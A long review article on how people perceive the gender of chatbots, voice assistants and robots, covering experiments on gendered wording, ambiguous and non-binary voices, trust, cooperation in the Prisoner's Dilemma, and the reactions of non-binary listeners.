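A text chatbot has no body or voice, which leaves its wording and the subject of the conversation as possible gender cues. Fadaei and colleagues tested both in an October 2026 experiment, in which 1,060 people had 5,264 usable conversations with three models. The researchers instructed each model to let its assigned number, from 0 to 6, shape its tone, wording and style, but gave no examples of such language. The model also had to chat informally, keep every message under 200 characters, use no emojis and never state its gender, and participants could not ask about it.

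The average ratings for each instruction were:

| Instruction to the model | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| 3, neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 1.45 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 1.49 |

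Wording alone changed perceived gender, but not by much. The average moved 2.5 points out of a possible 6 from one end of the instructions to the other. The researchers can't say whether the shift was limited because most people saw only moderate masculinity or femininity, or because they disagreed with one another.

The topic of conversation mattered mainly when the model had masculine instructions. People then rated chats about sports as the most masculine, followed by commuting and then relationships. These differences mostly faded as the instructions became more feminine. Of the three models, GPT-5.5 generally came across as the least masculine with masculine instructions, and Mistral Medium 3.5 came across as the most feminine with feminine ones.

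Some participants questioned the stereotypes. One treated football as a masculine cue but added, "then again, I watched a football game yesterday too and I'm a woman". Another chose the midpoint because men and women can both enjoy basketball. Only 19 participants identified as non-binary, genderfluid or agender, too few for the researchers to compare with the others. One non-binary participant described a model given the neutral instruction as a "straight sixth grade soccer mom just no real attitude at all" and rated it slightly feminine.

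### A slight masculine lean

The neutral instruction's average rating was 2.73, with a standard error of 0.05, so its distance from the midpoint of 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. But that distance is only about a fifth of the standard deviation, and the median rating was exactly 3. Judging by the averages for the instructions on either side, a model would need an instruction of about 3.3 to come across as neutral. Women rated the neutral chats as slightly more masculine than men did.

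The format is one possible reason for the lean. Participants associated short, direct replies with masculinity, and the 200-character limit and the ban on emojis pushed every chat in that direction. But this should have lowered all seven averages, and the two extreme ones (1.76 and 4.27) average 3.0, the midpoint. The two "slightly" instructions average 2.9, and the neutral one 2.7. The lean is therefore strongest where the cues are weakest, as it would be if people assume "male" by default. The models may also have been better at sounding feminine than masculine, which would hide any effect of the format at the extremes.

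Fadaei and colleagues connect the masculine lean to the feminist argument that societies treat masculinity as the default, so a seemingly neutral style can still come across as masculine. De Cet makes a similar case about robots and adds that many people first encounter them in films, where characters such as the Terminator and C-3PO are male.

The figure of 2.73 does not measure how people see a chatbot in ordinary use. The researchers instructed the models to write neutrally, using a numbered scale that also described the alternatives, and the models might write differently without that instruction. The researchers also told participants to judge the model's gender and give a reason every time, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may never think about its gender.

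Earlier studies come closer to such a baseline. Fadaei and colleagues cite Wong and Kim, who found in 2023 that people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than female, and that this depended partly on which of its abilities and roles they had in mind. They also cite Han, Lee and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that people tended to take gender-neutral chatbots for male, on both direct and indirect measures, although the chatbot's occupation could weaken this tendency.

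All three studies found a lean toward male, but they measured different things. The earlier two measured which gender people attach to a chatbot that nobody has gendered, while the 2026 experiment measured how masculine or feminine a particular conversation seemed. The smaller lean in 2026 is therefore no sign that the male default is fading. To test that, Fadaei and colleagues' experiment would need an eighth condition in which the model gets no instruction about gender.

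### Pronouns and grammar

Those chats were all in English, which makes neutrality comparatively easy because a chatbot can call itself "I" without revealing a gender. Only the people talking about it have to choose between "he", "she", "they" and "it". They often choose a gender even when the name doesn't suggest one. In the reviews and posts that Abercrombie and colleagues collected, users used a gendered pronoun for Google Assistant just under half the time. One reviewer wrote that "he is developing a personality".

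Other languages build gender into what the agent says about itself. In Italian, an assistant that describes itself as tired must use either *stanco* (masculine) or *stanca* (feminine). The masculine form is also the default for many professions. When De Cet, who is Italian, listed her mother as *direttrice*, the feminine word for "director", on a choir poster, her mother asked for the masculine *direttore* because it sounded more serious. De Cet suggests that grammatical gender is one reason people assume robots are male. Giving an agent an ambiguous voice won't do much to change this if its sentences are full of masculine endings.

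Japanese has several words for "I". *Boku* and *ore* are typical of men and *atashi* of women, while *watashi* suits anyone in formal speech. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) and a second study in 2025, Fujii and colleagues examined the effects of ChatGPT using such pronouns. Seaborn and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the pronouns' gendered meanings carry over from people to agents.

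The choice of pronoun is a gender cue that a designer can change without changing the voice. An agent with an ambiguous voice that calls itself *ore* strongly suggests to Japanese listeners that it is male. These pronouns also suggest traits such as age and formality, so swapping one for another changes more than the agent's apparent gender. Japanese speakers often leave the pronoun out, and an assistant can do the same. To avoid gender in Italian, the designer has to work around each gendered adjective.

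## Do ambiguous voices and non-binary labels weaken stereotypes?

Designers of ambiguous voices hope that people who can't tell an agent's gender will rely less on their beliefs about men and women. Researchers have looked for this effect in the traits people attribute to an agent, how much they trust it, and how they treat it. An agent's perceived gender can affect one of these without affecting the others. Someone may find a female-sounding assistant gentler than a male-sounding one but trust both equally, or describe the two in the same words but interrupt one of them more often.

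An ambiguous voice can weaken a stereotype only if male and female voices evoke it. If people trust male and female assistants equally, and trust an ambiguous one just as much, this suggests that the ambiguity didn't reduce trust, but not that it removed a bias.

Here too, an average can hide differences between listeners. If an ambiguous voice scores midway between a male and a female voice for dominance, all the listeners may have stereotyped it less, or half may have heard a man and half a woman, with each group applying the stereotype in full. To tell which happened, researchers have to group the ratings by the gender each listener heard.

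### The traits people ascribe to a voice

*Female by Default?* (Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein, 2021) compared high and low versions of male and female voices with an ambiguous voice. The ambiguous voice was the lowered Google voice, which 58% of listeners took for a man's. The 234 participants had an assistant help them book a flight or take a financial survey. According to National Geographic, they were more likely to call female voices "delicate" and "empathetic", and found male voices "dominant".

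Mahmood and Huang (2023) report in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* that people still associated the ambiguous voice with stereotypically feminine traits such as delicacy, sensitivity and an orientation towards family, much as they did the female voice. This is odd because more than half the listeners called the ambiguous voice male. One possible reason is that the researchers changed only the pitch of a woman's voice, leaving her resonance and intonation intact. Listeners may have judged gender from the pitch and character from everything else. If so, a designer who checks only which gender people hear could miss stereotypes that the voice still provokes.

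Längle, Schlögl and colleagues (2024), in *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, found almost the reverse. Their 318 participants heard a German-speaking shopping assistant offer a pen or some software in a female, male or non-binary voice. They then rated it on traits from the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, which sorts adjectives into stereotypically masculine and feminine ones. Most people took the non-binary voice for a man's, as the counts published by Längle and colleagues show:

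| Voice played | Heard as female | Heard as male | Heard as non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 79 | 1 | 1 |
| Male | 0 | 71 | 5 |
| Non-binary | 16 | 105 | 40 |

Even so, listeners did not attribute stereotypically gendered traits to the non-binary voice. This could mean that they stereotyped it less, or only that the test had a weaker signal to detect.

A divided audience would weaken the signal. Suppose that everyone who heard a man rated the voice d points more masculine than feminine, that everyone who heard a woman did the opposite, and that everyone who heard a non-binary person rated the two equally. The average difference for the non-binary voice would then be:

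(105 − 16) / 161 × d ≈ 0.55d

By the same reasoning, the male voice would average about 0.93d. The mixed audience alone would cut the effect by about 40%, even if no one stereotyped less. But the non-binary voice had twice as many listeners as the male one, which makes a small difference easier to detect. Given both factors, the test statistic for the non-binary voice should still be about 85% as large as the one for the male voice. So if listeners clearly stereotyped the male voice, the split in the audience is a poor explanation for the null result.

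A better explanation may be that the 105 people who thought they heard a man did not find the voice very masculine. That would be enough for a company that wants customers to ascribe fewer gendered traits to its assistant, but it would disappoint anyone who hopes that ambiguity changes how people think about gender, since the same listeners might stereotype a deeper voice as much as before. Comparing these 105 people with the 71 who correctly heard the male voice as male would help test this explanation, because both groups thought they were listening to a man.

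The analysis may also have missed a real difference. The published tables list 320 degrees of freedom for 161 listeners, which implies that the researchers treated each listener's masculine and feminine scores as if they came from two different people. That makes a difference harder to detect when the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

### Trust often doesn't depend on gender

Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the ambiguous voice and the gendered ones. They concluded that ambiguous voices have commercial potential. This is reasonable, since companies want to know that customers won't trust their products less, but the finding is not evidence that ambiguity made trust fairer.

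Experiments with robots have produced similar results. Bryant, Borenstein and Howard (2020), in *Why Should We Gender?*, asked people how much they would trust the robot Pepper to do various jobs, some stereotypically male or female. Trust in its competence did not differ significantly between the male, female and neutral versions. Perceived competence at an occupation predicted trust better than the robot's gender did. However, the neutral version was a weak test of neutrality because most participants judged it male.

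*Cobbler Stick With Your Reads* (2021) describes an experiment with 89 people. The researchers expected participants to trust a robot more when its task fitted its gender. They distinguished capacity trust, which concerns skill, from moral trust, which concerns sincerity and ethics. The type of task affected how competent the robot seemed and how much people trusted its abilities, but the robot's gender did not.

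A larger and more recent experiment found a gender stereotype about robots' tasks but no difference in trust. In *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, Grassini and Guidi (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and showed 314 people a picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot. Participants rated the masculine robot as better suited to stereotypically male tasks, such as repairing a bike or performing surgery (4.8 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). The robot's gender made no significant difference to ratings for stereotypically female tasks, such as childcare, or to a combined score for trusting the robot, wanting to interact with it and accepting its help.

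Grassini and Guidi found stereotyping, but not in their measure of trust. They did not include a neutral robot, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a less gendered body would have closed the gap for male tasks. The pictures also differed in more than gender, since the masculine robot had broad shoulders and the feminine one had pink accents.

Gender sometimes affects trust, as it did in Han and colleagues' experiment with AI managers' faces. Trust in the ambiguous managers fell between trust in the male and female ones. Han and colleagues grouped the managers by the gender each participant saw, so the middle score can't be explained by some participants seeing a man and others a woman. But trust in the ambiguous managers did not differ significantly from trust in the others, so the middle score is only a hint that ambiguity weakens the bias.

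### How people treat an assistant that makes mistakes

Mahmood and Huang observed people's behaviour and asked for their opinions. They invited participants to test a smart speaker by ordering items from six shopping lists, each with a different assistant. An experimenter hidden behind a partition in the same room controlled what the speaker said. Once per list, the speaker confused two words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower". After correcting the mistake, it either apologised or offered a $10 credit. Each participant heard both responses in a feminine, a masculine and an ambiguous voice. The researchers analysed data from 21 women and 19 men. They excluded the only non-binary participant because they could not analyse a group of one.

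The ambiguous voice was a male voice raised by two semitones. In a pilot, 16 people rated it 3.25 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), which the researchers considered close enough to the midpoint to use. In the main experiment, it averaged 3.93. Participants also found it the least humanlike of the three voices, so they were mostly comparing a female voice, a male voice and a rather robotic male voice.

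The main finding about traits was that participants rated the ambiguous voice as less warm than the feminine one (3.8 against 4.0 out of 5). The researchers suggest that ambiguity could detach assistants from the stereotype of feminine warmth. But the voice also sounded masculine and artificial, and either quality could have made it seem colder. A general dislike of voices that people can't place could have had the same effect, and *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports evidence of such a dislike. With 2026 software, an ambiguous voice could sound as human as the other two, which would at least rule out artificiality as an explanation.

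The researchers had expected people to find the masculine voice more competent, but participants rated the feminine one higher. Participants therefore showed no stereotype of male competence that the ambiguous voice could have weakened.

Participants' gender affected their behaviour more clearly than the voice's gender did. When the assistant made a mistake, men talked over it in 19.8% of tasks and women in 9.6%, and the voice made no significant difference. Men also smiled, nodded, frowned or otherwise reacted about twice as often to the feminine voice as to the masculine one (1.08 times per task against 0.53). The gap was wider when the assistant apologised (1.47 against 0.61). These counts combine friendly and unfriendly reactions, so men were more expressive with the feminine voice but did not necessarily treat it better.

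Mahmood and Huang found one effect specific to the ambiguous voice. Participants and the assistant talked over each other less when it apologised (0.08 times per task) than when it offered money (0.33). The researchers infer that an apologetic ambiguous assistant can elicit politeness. The result seems too weak to support this, since their tables contain more than 60 statistical tests and about three would be significant by chance alone. They describe the work as an initial exploration and recommend studying assistants in people's homes, where users may behave more freely than in a laboratory.

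### Cooperating with partners labelled non-binary

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a stricter test of treatment, because participants lose money if they are generous. Bazazi and colleagues used it to compare female and male labels with two alternatives. In each round, the participant and a partner chose at the same time whether to "go team" (cooperate) or "go solo" (defect), and earned points that counted towards a cash bonus:

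| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 70 points each | Participant 0, partner 100 |
| **Participant defects** | Participant 100, partner 0 | 30 points each |

The payoff of 0 for cooperating alone comes from a related experiment, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), which gave the same 30 points for mutual defection. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates, a participant can expect these points:

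cooperate: 70p

defect: 100p + 30(1 − p) = 70p + 30

Defecting earns 30 points more on average, whatever the partner is likely to do. But two players who both defect get 30 each when they could have had 70.

Participants also predicted what their partner would do. Together, the choice and the prediction point to one of four motives:

| | Expects the partner to cooperate | Expects the partner to defect |
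|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | Seeks mutual benefit | Cooperates unconditionally, or irrationally |
| **Defects** | Exploits the partner | Defects mutually, often from distrust |

The 402 participants, all in the United Kingdom, played ten rounds in July 2023, with a new partner in each round. In eight of the rounds, a label described the partner as a human or a bot and as male, female, "non-binary/fluid" or not identifying with a gender. The researchers told participants that the bots had learned the game by watching people and then had to choose a gender identity. In fact, a computer picked every partner's move at random. The partners therefore behaved alike on average, and any difference in treatment came from what participants believed about the labels.

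In the results below, the last three columns combine human and AI partners, and the last two are calculated from the published counts.

| Partner's label | Cooperation with humans | Cooperation with AI | Exploitation as a share of defections | Exploitation as a share of all games | Exploitation when expecting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 48.6% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 18.4% | 11% | 28% |
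| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 22% | 34% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% | 19% | 31% |

People cooperated most with partners labelled female and least with those labelled male. They defected against male partners mostly out of distrust, but often defected against female partners to exploit them.

The last column helps to explain this. Participants expected 73% of female partners to cooperate, but only 40% of male ones. When they expected cooperation, they exploited female and male partners equally often. They exploited female partners almost twice as often overall because a flattering stereotype, that women are cooperative, gave them more chances to do so. The female label does not seem to have made participants greedier.

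Participants did not distrust non-binary partners the way they distrusted men, but they still exploited them, as they did women. They exploited non-binary partners in 22% of all games, slightly more often than female ones. They also seem to have been more willing to exploit a non-binary partner whom they expected to cooperate (34%, against 28% for female partners). That gap is only a lead for future research, because it comes from a later recalculation and each participant contributed several games. Bazazi and colleagues' own tests found that male partners differed from the rest, with no clear difference between the other three labels.

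People cooperated with AI partners almost as often as with humans. When they defected, exploitation was more often the motive against AI (40.6% of defections) than against humans (29.5%).

Bazazi and colleagues conclude that giving AI a gender can make people more willing to cooperate with it, because earlier studies found less cooperation with genderless AI than with humans. Their own data give some reason for doubt. In the two opening rounds, participants saw only "human" or "bot", with no mention of gender. The published totals imply that about 56% cooperated with the plain bot, against an average of 48% for the four kinds of bot with gender labels. People may simply have become less cooperative as the game went on, but the figures suggest that telling people an agent has no gender is different from not mentioning gender.

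### From a label to a voice

The label "non-binary" told everyone who read it what gender the partner was supposed to be, but in Längle and colleagues' study only a quarter of listeners heard the non-binary voice as non-binary. If people treat an agent according to the gender they hear, most of those listeners might have treated the voice like a partner labelled male, cooperating with it less and exploiting it less. The label could also bring in attitudes towards non-binary people, which a voice that only sounds unclear may not. Testing this would take a version of the game in which partners speak and participants report the gender they hear.

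Conversation might also matter more than a label. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with language models before each choice about whether to cooperate. They cooperated as often with models designed to act fairly as with other people, even though they knew which partners were machines. The models had no gender labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether gender bias would persist after such a conversation.

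Other researchers have replicated part of the result with human partners. In all three experiments in *Social overshadowing*, participants were more likely to cooperate with women than with men, though only by about four to five points. The results for AI may not hold outside Britain. The 2025 comparison of countries found that Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans (36% against 49%), while people in Japan treated the two almost the same.

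The direction of the bias can also change with the task. At the University of Limerick, participants paid a male-looking assistant more than a female-looking one, whereas the British players were more generous to partners labelled female. Dividing money after a job may draw on beliefs about whose work is worth more, while the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on beliefs about who can be trusted. An ambiguous design might therefore reduce one bias but not the other.

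Bazazi and colleagues share UNESCO's worry that the habits people form with gendered AI will carry over to how they treat each other. The five main experiments here each measured a single session, which is too short to see a habit form. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) makes the worry more plausible. Its participants played repeatedly with partners that always cooperated, always defected, copied the player's last move or chose at random. The researchers found signs that playing with bots affected later play with people, but they varied only the partner's strategy, not its gender.

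Martin and Slepian (2018) report five studies in which giving a gender to non-human things reduced gender stereotyping of people. Their explanation is that a thing with a gender but no sex reminds people that gender is separate from biology. If this also applies to assistants, an obviously mechanical assistant called "she" might weaken stereotypes, so making assistants ambiguous would not be the only option. It may not apply to a realistic female voice, because it sounds as if it came from a woman's body.

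## Do people dislike voices they cannot place?

People like a product slightly less when a voice of uncertain gender describes it. The best evidence comes from *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*, which reports five experiments with 3,684 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and Mohsenin's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Less Explored Aspects of Disfluency*, gives the full results.

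In each experiment, people online heard a synthetic voice describe a household product and rated how much they liked the product from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The last column below divides the gap by the standard deviation of the ratings, which shows how large it is compared with ordinary differences of opinion:

d = (average for clear voice − average for ambiguous voice) / standard deviation

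These values of d are calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | Clearly male or female voice | Ambiguous voice | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Siri, against a male voice | 5.04 | 4.76 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 1: Siri, against a female voice | 5.04 | 4.67 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 2: toothpaste | 5.40 | 5.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3: toothpaste | 5.12 | 4.72 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3: coffee | 4.69 | 4.25 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
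| 3: cordless drill | 4.83 | 4.35 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 3: detergent | 4.82 | 4.10 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 4: voice without a name | 4.89 | 4.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 4: voice named David | 4.98 | 4.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 5: after instructions in a female voice | 5.35 | 5.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 5: after instructions in the ambiguous voice | 5.17 | 5.24 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

In Experiment 1, 602 people compared Siri's ambiguous voice with its male or female one. Siri's voices also differ in pace and pronunciation, so the later experiments used two versions of the same voice. Experiment 2 had 207 participants and used a female voice called Sophie, which the researchers lowered by one semitone to make it ambiguous and raised by one semitone to make it clearly female.

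Experiment 3 extended this to two male and two female voices, each with its own product. The 472 people who completed it rated every product twice, a week apart, once with each version of the voice. The gap appeared whether the researchers had raised a man's voice or lowered a woman's, so a general preference for high or low voices can't explain it. The gap also appeared in Experiment 4, where each of the 1,799 participants heard only one voice and so couldn't compare it with another.

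The effect is consistent but mostly small. Every average for an ambiguous voice is above the midpoint of 4, so people still liked the products, but nobody asked them whether they liked the voice.

The voices were also only moderately ambiguous. On a scale from 1 (clearly one gender) to 4 (highly ambiguous), they averaged between 2.1 and 3.0 when they had no name. Siri's voice, which was probably Quinn, scored lowest. In *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025), listeners tended to hear Quinn as female, especially when they saw a woman's portrait at the same time. A more ambiguous voice might do worse, but the most ambiguous voice in Experiment 3, the drill's, did not have the largest gap.

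### Unease, categories and prejudice

The researchers build on a well-known finding that people tend to judge information less favourably when it is hard to process, for example because of poor audio. They propose that difficulty in telling a speaker's gender works the same way, creating unease, which they call social disfluency, that affects what people think of the product.

People found it harder to judge the speaker's gender from the ambiguous voices. In Experiment 2, they rated this difficulty at 3.2 out of 7 for the ambiguous voice and 2.0 for the female one. This difference statistically accounted for 0.12 points of the 0.20-point gap, but in Experiment 1 it accounted for only 0.08 of 0.32 points. Siri's ambiguous voice also made the information slightly harder to take in, which accounted for another 0.09 points. The two versions of Sophie did not differ in this respect.

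It is plausible that people felt uneasy, but none of the experiments measured unease directly. After people had rated the products, the researchers asked them how difficult it was to judge the speaker's gender.

The difficulty may arise partly because people want to sort voices into male and female and can't. A 2015 experiment on faces by Winkielman, Olszanowski and Gola suggests that sorting matters. People rated gender-ambiguous faces more favourably than other faces overall, but their ratings of the ambiguous faces fell if they first had to say whether each face was male or female.

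Experiment 4 tested this idea by telling half the participants that the voice was called David. The name made the ambiguous voice seem less ambiguous (1.9 versus 2.3). But the gap in liking grew from 0.33 to 0.56 points instead of shrinking, though the increase was not statistically significant. Mohsenin concludes that difficulty categorizing the voice is not the cause of the gap. However, a man's name may sound wrong for a voice that isn't clearly a man's, and that mismatch could have cancelled out any benefit.

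The researchers also considered prejudice as an explanation, since listeners may associate such voices with LGBTQ people. Participants in Experiment 4 rated their agreement with three statements, including one that they would rather not have an LGBTQ person living in their apartment building. Their answers were not significantly related to how much they liked the product, and controlling for those answers barely changed the gap. Open prejudice is therefore an unlikely explanation, but people may not admit to prejudice in a survey or may be unaware of it.

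### Does the effect wear off with exposure?

The researchers favour the explanation that people find ambiguous voices unfamiliar because they rarely hear them. If so, the effect should fade as people hear more of them.

Experiment 5 tested this with 604 people and 35 seconds of speech. Half heard the instructions from the female version of Sophie and half from the ambiguous version. Everyone then heard the female version describe one hand soap and the ambiguous version describe another. The usual gap appeared only among people who had heard the female instructions.

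However, most of that change came from the female voice. After instructions in the ambiguous voice, the average was 0.12 points higher for the soap with the ambiguous voice and 0.18 points lower for the soap with the female voice. People may prefer a voice they have already heard, whatever its gender. Each group heard one of the two voices for an extra 35 seconds, and no group read the instructions silently for comparison.

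A replication with 300 people and Siri's voices fits the familiarity explanation better. Averaged over the two orders in which people heard the voices, ambiguous instructions raised the ambiguous voice's rating by about 0.18 points and lowered the male voice's rating by only 0.04. The overall result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Researchers have exposed people to an ambiguous voice for less than a minute and then had them rate that same voice. This evidence may be enough for a company whose customers hear one assistant every day. It doesn't show that people who get used to one ambiguous voice will respond better to another, or to a person who sounds that way. The researchers tested no human voices, and no one seems to have followed listeners over weeks.

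Neuenswander, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) give some reason to expect a wider effect. They played people men's and women's voices altered to sound more feminine, then unaltered voices. People then found the unaltered men's voices more masculine and more attractive. After hearing voices altered to sound more masculine, they likewise found unaltered women's voices more feminine and more attractive. Listeners evidently adjust their idea of a normal voice to what they have just heard. But this experiment measured reactions to ordinary voices, so it doesn't show that ambiguous ones become more likeable.

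### Smaller studies

The smaller studies are less consistent. In *Contextual Perceptions of Feminine-, Masculine- and Gender-Ambiguous-Sounding Conversational Agents*, Lopatovska, Brown and Korshakova (2022) tested an Alexa app whose ambiguous voice was inspired by Q. According to De Cet and colleagues, 26 of 65 participants preferred this voice to a gendered one. Even if the other 39 all preferred the gendered voice, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. Participants called the ambiguous voice slow, monotone and weird, but also said it had a good timbre.

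The 13 participants in a study by Christiansen and colleagues described the robot's "gender-neutral" voice as annoying and wanted a different one. Their annoyance may have had nothing to do with the gender they heard.

Jestin, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Wording and Gendered Voices on Acceptability of Voice Assistants*, had 18 drivers watch videos of a self-driving car while a voice announced, for example, that they needed to take over in fog. The drivers rated three voices on 16 qualities from 1 to 5, and the voices differed significantly on only two:

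| Voice | Artificial | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew (male) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Joanna (female) | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Jordan (ambiguous) | 3.5 | 2.7 |

With 16 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance. Jordan's average of 2.7 also means that, on balance, the drivers slightly disagreed that the voice was undesirable. They rated Jordan significantly more undesirable than Matthew, but not significantly more than Joanna.

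Reactions also vary with the listener and the voice. Women trusted Tolmeijer and colleagues' ambiguous voice more than men did, and De Cet and colleagues found that six ambiguous voices did not all make the same impression.

### Ambiguous or just artificial?

These results are hard to interpret because people may have disliked Jordan for sounding like a distorted recording of Joanna, rather than for being hard to place. Jestin and colleagues made Jordan by changing the pitch, speed and volume of Joanna. Participants called Jordan "artificial" and "freaky", and one heard an "artificial female" voice. Jestin and colleagues warn against concluding that people prefer gendered voices in general, because their results apply only to the three voices they tested.

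The same problem affects many of the ambiguous voices in this research, because researchers often made them by altering an ordinary voice. *Effects of gender neutralization on the anthropomorphism of voices* (Becker-Asano, 2023) reports that Kuch and colleagues' filter made both human and synthetic voices sound less humanlike. The effect was larger for the human voices, perhaps because they sounded more natural to begin with.

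Kuch, Nasir and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this problem in a later experiment, *Evaluating Gender Ambiguity, Novelty and Anthropomorphism in Humming and Talking Voices*. Their filter had left crackling sounds in recordings of two men and two women, so they added noise and short gaps to every recording, including the unfiltered ones. The 49 listeners still found the filtered voices less humanlike and less familiar. This is some evidence that ambiguity itself makes a voice sound odd, but the added noise may not have hidden all of the filter's damage. The researchers also didn't ask which voices people liked.

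Mohsenin's experiments have a better control, since the researchers shifted both versions of a voice by the same amount, which should have damaged both about equally. But the two versions may not sound equally natural. A man's voice lowered in pitch still sounds like an ordinary man with a deeper voice. Raising the pitch without changing the resonance of his vocal tract produces a combination that listeners rarely hear. The researchers never asked how robotic the voices sounded, so they can't rule out a difference in naturalness.

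The largest gap in Experiment 3 was for the detergent, whose voice was a lowered version of "Joanna", apparently the same Amazon voice that Jestin and colleagues turned into Jordan. That voice may sound worse when altered, though people may also have had particular expectations about who talks about detergent.

In an earlier test by Mohsenin (2021), 109 people all heard the same altered voice, so the sound quality did not differ between them. Those who found its gender more ambiguous liked the product less, but the relationship was weak (r = −0.22, or about 5% of the variation). It is also possible that people who enjoyed the recording less paid less attention to the speaker, and may have found the gender more ambiguous for that reason.

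A listening test by Cerence suggests that sound quality, rather than ambiguity, may explain why people dislike some of these voices. The company's *Diversity in voice assistants* describes software that gradually changes a female voice into a male one. If people disliked ambiguity, the voice should become less pleasant towards the middle and recover as it starts to sound male. Cerence reports no such dip, only a slight decline as the software alters the signal more. The company was promoting this software and reports the result without figures, so the finding needs independent confirmation. The test is still useful because the two explanations predict different curves.

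### An experiment to separate them

*Design Principles for Voice Perception* (Dennler, 2025) recommends keeping voices equally clear and realistic across perceived genders. This is difficult because gender ambiguity may itself make a voice seem less human. If it does, matching voices on listeners' ratings of how humanlike they sound would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025) reported that 75 listeners often mistook synthetic voices for human ones but found them less attractive on average.

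A better experiment would start with unaltered recordings of people. Researchers could find 20 speakers whose gender listeners can't readily tell, and 20 men and 20 women whose gender is obvious. They would then copy all 60 voices with the same current software. For a third set, they would shift the pitch of the obvious voices, once towards the ambiguous range and once by the same amount away from it, as in Experiment 3. Each participant would hear one voice describe one product, rate the product and the voice, and only then say what gender they heard and how sure they were.

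The explanations predict different gaps between the clear and ambiguous voices:

| If people dislike | Human recordings | Synthetic copies | Pitch-shifted voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Artificial sound | No gap | No gap, if the copies are equally good | Gap |
| Both | Gap | Gap | Larger gap |

The human recordings matter most because bad synthesis can't explain a gap there. Using many speakers would keep one irritating voice from determining the result.

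The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n = 16 / d²

Detecting a d of 0.2, typical of the smaller gaps in Mohsenin's experiments, would take 400 people per group. Having everyone rate both kinds of voice would reduce the total to about 200, still more than ten times as many as Jestin and colleagues had.

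The same experiment could properly test whether exposure makes people like ambiguous voices more. Some participants would use an assistant with an ambiguous voice for a month, while others used one with an obviously male or female voice. Everyone would then rate that ambiguous voice and a new ambiguous voice. If the first group rated only the familiar voice higher than the second group did, they would have got used to one speaker, not to ambiguity.

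## What do non-binary people think of these voices and faces?

At least two research teams have played Sam, the non-binary voice from 2020, to enough non-binary people to compare their responses with those of men and women. In a survey published in 2023, non-binary people favoured Sam more than other people did. In a 2025 experiment, non-binary participants trusted six ambiguous voices, including Sam, less than other participants did.

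Danielescu and colleagues ran the survey of 1,010 people to evaluate Sam, which they had made with help from non-binary people. Non-binary respondents were more likely than cisgender ones to prefer a non-binary voice assistant. According to De Cet and colleagues, non-binary respondents also gave Sam much higher scores for trust and intelligence than they gave the masculine and feminine voices. But they preferred Sam less strongly than men preferred the masculine voice and women preferred the feminine one. Synthetic speech has improved a great deal in the six years since Sam was made.

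For the experiment, De Cet and colleagues recruited 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in the UK in February 2025. Participants heard each voice give the same eight-second greeting from a robot tour guide and rated it on 24 items, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The researchers combined the items into five scales. Trust, for example, covered words such as "reliable" and "competent", and aversion covered "scary", "annoying" and "frustrating". These are the averages for all 222 people:

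| Voice | Accent | Trust | Appeal | Comfort | Human-likeness | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | British | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Blue | American | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Can_2 | American | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Can_1 | American | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Mini | Indian | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Sam | American | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

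Sam had the worst average on every scale, though it was not significantly less trusted than Mini or less human-like than Can_1. Across the six voices, non-binary participants rated trust and human-likeness lower than men and women did, and aversion higher than women did. De Cet and colleagues also say in their discussion that non-binary participants found the voices less appealing and less comforting, but their tests showed no significant overall difference between the groups on those two scales.

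### How both results can be true

Danielescu and colleagues asked which voice people preferred, while De Cet and colleagues compared how highly different groups rated the same voices. A group can prefer Sam to the alternatives and still give it a lower score than other people do. With invented trust ratings, this could look as follows:

| Listeners | Sam | A conventional male or female voice | Difference |
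|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| Men and women | 3.8 | 4.8 | −1.0 |

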